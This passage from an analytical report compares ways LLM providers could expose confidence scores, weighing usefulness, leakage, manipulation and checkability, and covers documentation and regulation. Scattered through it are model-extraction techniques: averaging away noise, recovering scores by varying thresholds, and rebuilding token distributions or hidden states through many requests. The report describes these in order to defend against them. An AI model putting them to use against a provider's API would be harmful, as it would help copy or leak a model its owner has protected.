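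Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured how much noise it takes to stop copying. A Qwen2.5 teacher with 7 billion parameters returned a score for each option in 12,042 multiple-choice questions, and three smaller models learned from those scores. The highest-scoring option counted as the teacher's answer, so noise also made the teacher less accurate:

| Teacher's accuracy | Gain for 0.5B student | Gain for 1.5B student | Gain for 3B student |
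|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0% (no noise) | 7.0 points | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 68.2% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 61.2% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 53.1% | 2.3 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

The noise that eliminated the two larger students' gains also reduced the teacher's accuracy by about a quarter. Few paying customers would accept that, and Wang and colleagues propose that providers add noise only for accounts they suspect of copying. A customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers, perhaps without knowing it, so the team advises providers not to use the method in safety-critical products.

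A copier can also average the noise away. In a test with image classifiers, a student model that learned from one noisy response per image reached 50.0% accuracy. Averaging 16 responses per image raised this to 60.4%, almost the same as without noise. When the same image always received the same noise, accuracy stayed at 50.3%, although a copier could get around this by changing each image slightly. Carlini and colleagues examined the same kind of fixed noise as a defence against extraction, and found that more noise made extraction harder but the output less useful.

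Older work on BERT, an earlier type of language model, is even less encouraging. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) found that all but one of the defences tested failed unless the original model lost significant accuracy. The copy could then be more accurate than the original. Some forms of noise also made the copy leak more private information.

### One score in a few levels

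A single score can be coarse and still useful if the provider chooses the levels well. This table divides the scores from Alves and Vermeersch's probe at the thresholds for 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy. The accuracy of each level follows from their coverage figures:

| Level | Share of answers | Correct within the level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 38% | 97% |
| 3 | 24% | 92% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% |
| 1 | 15% | 28% |

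A developer who accepts answers at levels 3 and 4 gets 62% coverage at 95% accuracy, the same as with the full score. The levels reveal at most two bits per answer, but the developer can't aim for other accuracy targets, such as 99%.

These percentages apply only to answers like those in the test. On new datasets, a fixed threshold let through more errors. The provider should number the levels instead of labelling them "97% accurate", and developers should grade some of the answers they receive to measure each level's accuracy. Grading 100 answers per level would measure it to within about 3 to 9 percentage points.

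Levels also suit people who don't work with probabilities. Lucas and colleagues argue that raw log-probabilities make sense to an engineer but not to a compliance officer.

### Scores that cloud companies already offer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer scores for generated text, but these measure whether an answer agrees with documents the developer supplies. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes Google's version. The developer sends an answer and up to 200 reference texts, and within half a second gets a score from 0 to 1 that "loosely approximates" the share of claims those texts support. Each sentence counts as one claim, and a partly supported sentence counts as unsupported.

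In Google's example, the reference texts are about the film *Titanic*. An answer that names the right director but lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars scores 0.54, because only one of its two sentences has full support. Google also says the score indicates "overall accuracy", which overstates what it shows. If a reference text named the wrong director, an answer that repeated the error could score highly.

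According to its *Quickstart*, Microsoft reports the share of the text that lacks support. It can also correct an answer, for example by changing a product's version number to match the source. The check supports only English.

According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Amazon's check scores both grounding and relevance, so it needs the user's question as well as a source. None of the three checks needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they reveal almost nothing about that model, but they can't help when a model answers from memory.

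### Answering only above a threshold

Amazon's service comes close to a setting that returns an answer only if confidence exceeds a chosen value $p$. It blocks answers that score below the developer's threshold and sends a preset message instead. AWS suggests a high threshold for a financial product that serves customers. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* specifies that the result contains the score, the threshold and the action taken, so developers can still examine these decisions.

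A provider could offer the same setting for correctness without disclosing the score. Each request would reveal only whether the score was above $p$, but a customer could work out the score by varying $p$. If the same answer always got the same score, seven requests would be enough to find it to within 0.01.

The main drawback is that the developer never sees the withheld answers. With Alves and Vermeersch's probe and a 95% accuracy target, most of the withheld answers would have been right, and a reviewer could have approved those quickly instead of starting from scratch. Returning every answer with a pass or fail mark would fix this and reveal no more about the score.

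A provider could also train the model itself to follow the setting. Suppose training awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-p/(1-p)$ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if $q > p$. At $p = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The model would still need a good estimate of $q$, and developers would have to check that it declined at the right times.

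### Probes trained on the developer's grades

A provider could train a separate probe for each developer without sharing any hidden states. It would attach an identifier to each answer and store the corresponding hidden state for a few weeks. The developer would grade a sample of answers and send back their identifiers, each marked right or wrong. The provider would fit the probe on most of these grades, test it on the rest, and return the probe's score for each new answer along with the answer.

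This would take little storage or computation. For a model with a hidden state of 2,304 numbers, like Alves and Vermeersch's, the stored states for 10,000 answers would take up about 46 megabytes. Scoring an answer would take roughly a millionth of the computation the model needs to write one token. The provider would have to protect the stored states, since they contain information about customers' text.

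The grades can cover things other than factual accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch suggest training on safety or compliance labels to get a risk score, which an agent could check before acting. A developer who changed providers could keep the graded answers but not the probe.

Unlimited use of probes could reveal more about a model's hidden state than a single score does. The log-odds of a probe's score are a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so someone who trained thousands of probes on different labels could, in principle, combine their exact scores to reconstruct the hidden state up to a linear transformation. Providers could make this impractical by limiting the number of probes per customer and returning levels instead of exact scores.

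### Fuller access for researchers and auditors

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research on how language models behave. Outsiders can't be sure which version they are testing, or whether a result comes from the model or from the software around it, such as a hidden prompt or a filter. They also can't see the probabilities that many tests need.

For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model understands that someone could stuff a sweater with leaves to make a pillow, but not with water. The direct test is to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", but the 20 most likely tokens may include neither word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early commercial model, that has returned probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

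Offering every customer the probabilities of tokens they name would bring back the risk that providers reduced by restricting logit bias. At 20 tokens per request, a customer could recover the full distribution over a 100,000-token vocabulary in 5,000 requests. A provider could instead limit the feature to verified researchers, and cap and log their requests.

If providers vet who gets access, they could turn away their critics. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this for large online platforms by having a national regulator decide which researchers get access to internal data. Auditors of language models could work under similar rules and run a provider's confidence score on private test questions.

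Michaelov and colleagues also want providers to let users select exact versions and to keep old ones available. They cite tests in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. But their main advice is to use open-weight models wherever possible. Doing so works for general questions about language models but can't show how reliable a particular closed model's scores are.

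### What the documentation should include

A provider should state exactly what a score predicts, so that customers don't mistake agreement with a source for truth. It should list the tasks and languages it tested, give calibration error, ROC-AUC and coverage for each task, and compare the score with a simple alternative such as reply length. Hsiao also recommends reporting how widely scores spread, because two scores can lead to equally accurate decisions but differ greatly in how finely they grade answers.

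The documentation should also name the exact model version, and the provider should give notice before changing the model or the score. Without notice, customers can lose a signal unexpectedly, as happened with Google's grounded search, which used to return a confidence value for each source that supported a passage. In *When google grounded search confidence search are missing?*, Stanka (2025) reported that these values were missing on 17 June 2025, although the developer was using the same model as the day before. In *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store ?*, Quentin_Lior described a similar loss for answers based on a company's own documents, and a reply said that Google had documented no change.

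Google's documentation later became inconsistent. According to pub.dev's *confidenceScores property*, which documents a software library for Google's API, the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A Google Cloud reference for another library still describes a list with one score per source. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few months would let developers grade answers from both and choose a new threshold before the old one stopped working.

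### Voluntary provision, procurement and law

Developers on the companies' forums mostly want any signal that works and stays available. OWASP recommends restricting or obscuring logprobs for security. A single uncertainty score could satisfy the developers and follow OWASP's advice, but researchers like Michaelov and colleagues would still lack the token probabilities they need.

**Voluntary provision** lets each company choose a design that suits its models and improve it quickly. The best objection is that a company can withdraw the signal at any time, which would hurt developers who have built a product around a score.

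Under **procurement conditions**, large buyers such as hospitals or government departments would refuse to buy a model without a tested score. The best objection is that this could exclude the most accurate model. Suppose a buyer can review 200 of every 1,000 answers. A model that is right 95% of the time and has no score makes 50 errors, and random review catches 10 of them. A model that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors, and a good score might direct reviewers to 60 of them. Both leave 40 errors, so the buyer gains nothing by insisting on a score. Buyers could instead specify the error rate they will accept after review and let suppliers decide how to achieve it.

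A legal mandate would protect small developers, who can't negotiate such terms. The strongest objection is that providers could comply by returning useless numbers. If a law required logprobs, providers of reasoning models could return answer probabilities that are nearly always close to 1. If it required calibrated scores, they could return the model's average accuracy every time. A law could instead require any company that offers a score to publish test results, but companies could avoid this requirement by not offering a score.

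### The designs compared

The entries on checkability and on leakage from single scores mostly follow from how each design works, and the rest come mainly from experiments. A blank cell means none of the studies measured the effect.

| Design | Usefulness | Leakage | Ease of manipulation | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20 logprobs for every token | Good for short answers, poor for long text | Logit precision, memorised text, some help with copying | Training can push values towards 1 | High, since developers can calculate their own scores |
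| Logprobs for a marked field | Better than averaging the whole reply, poor after reasoning | Same kinds, but far fewer numbers | Training can push values towards 1 | High with graded answers |
| Rounded logprobs | | Mixed results in older classifiers | | Small model changes become harder to detect |
| Noisy logprobs | Poor at levels that stop copying | Lower, but averaging can undo fresh noise | | |
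| One score in four levels | Full coverage at the chosen accuracy targets | At most two bits per answer | Provider can return a constant | Good with graded answers |
| Answer only above $p$ | Same as the underlying score, but withholds many right answers | One bit per request | | Partial, since withheld answers stay hidden |
| Probe trained on the developer's grades | 62% coverage at 95% accuracy in one small model | | Further training can shift scores | Good, using grades kept out of training |
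| Cloud grounding score | | Almost nothing about the model that wrote the answer | | Good, by comparing the answer with its sources |
| Fuller access for verified users | Allows research that text alone can't support | Potentially the final layer | | Highest |
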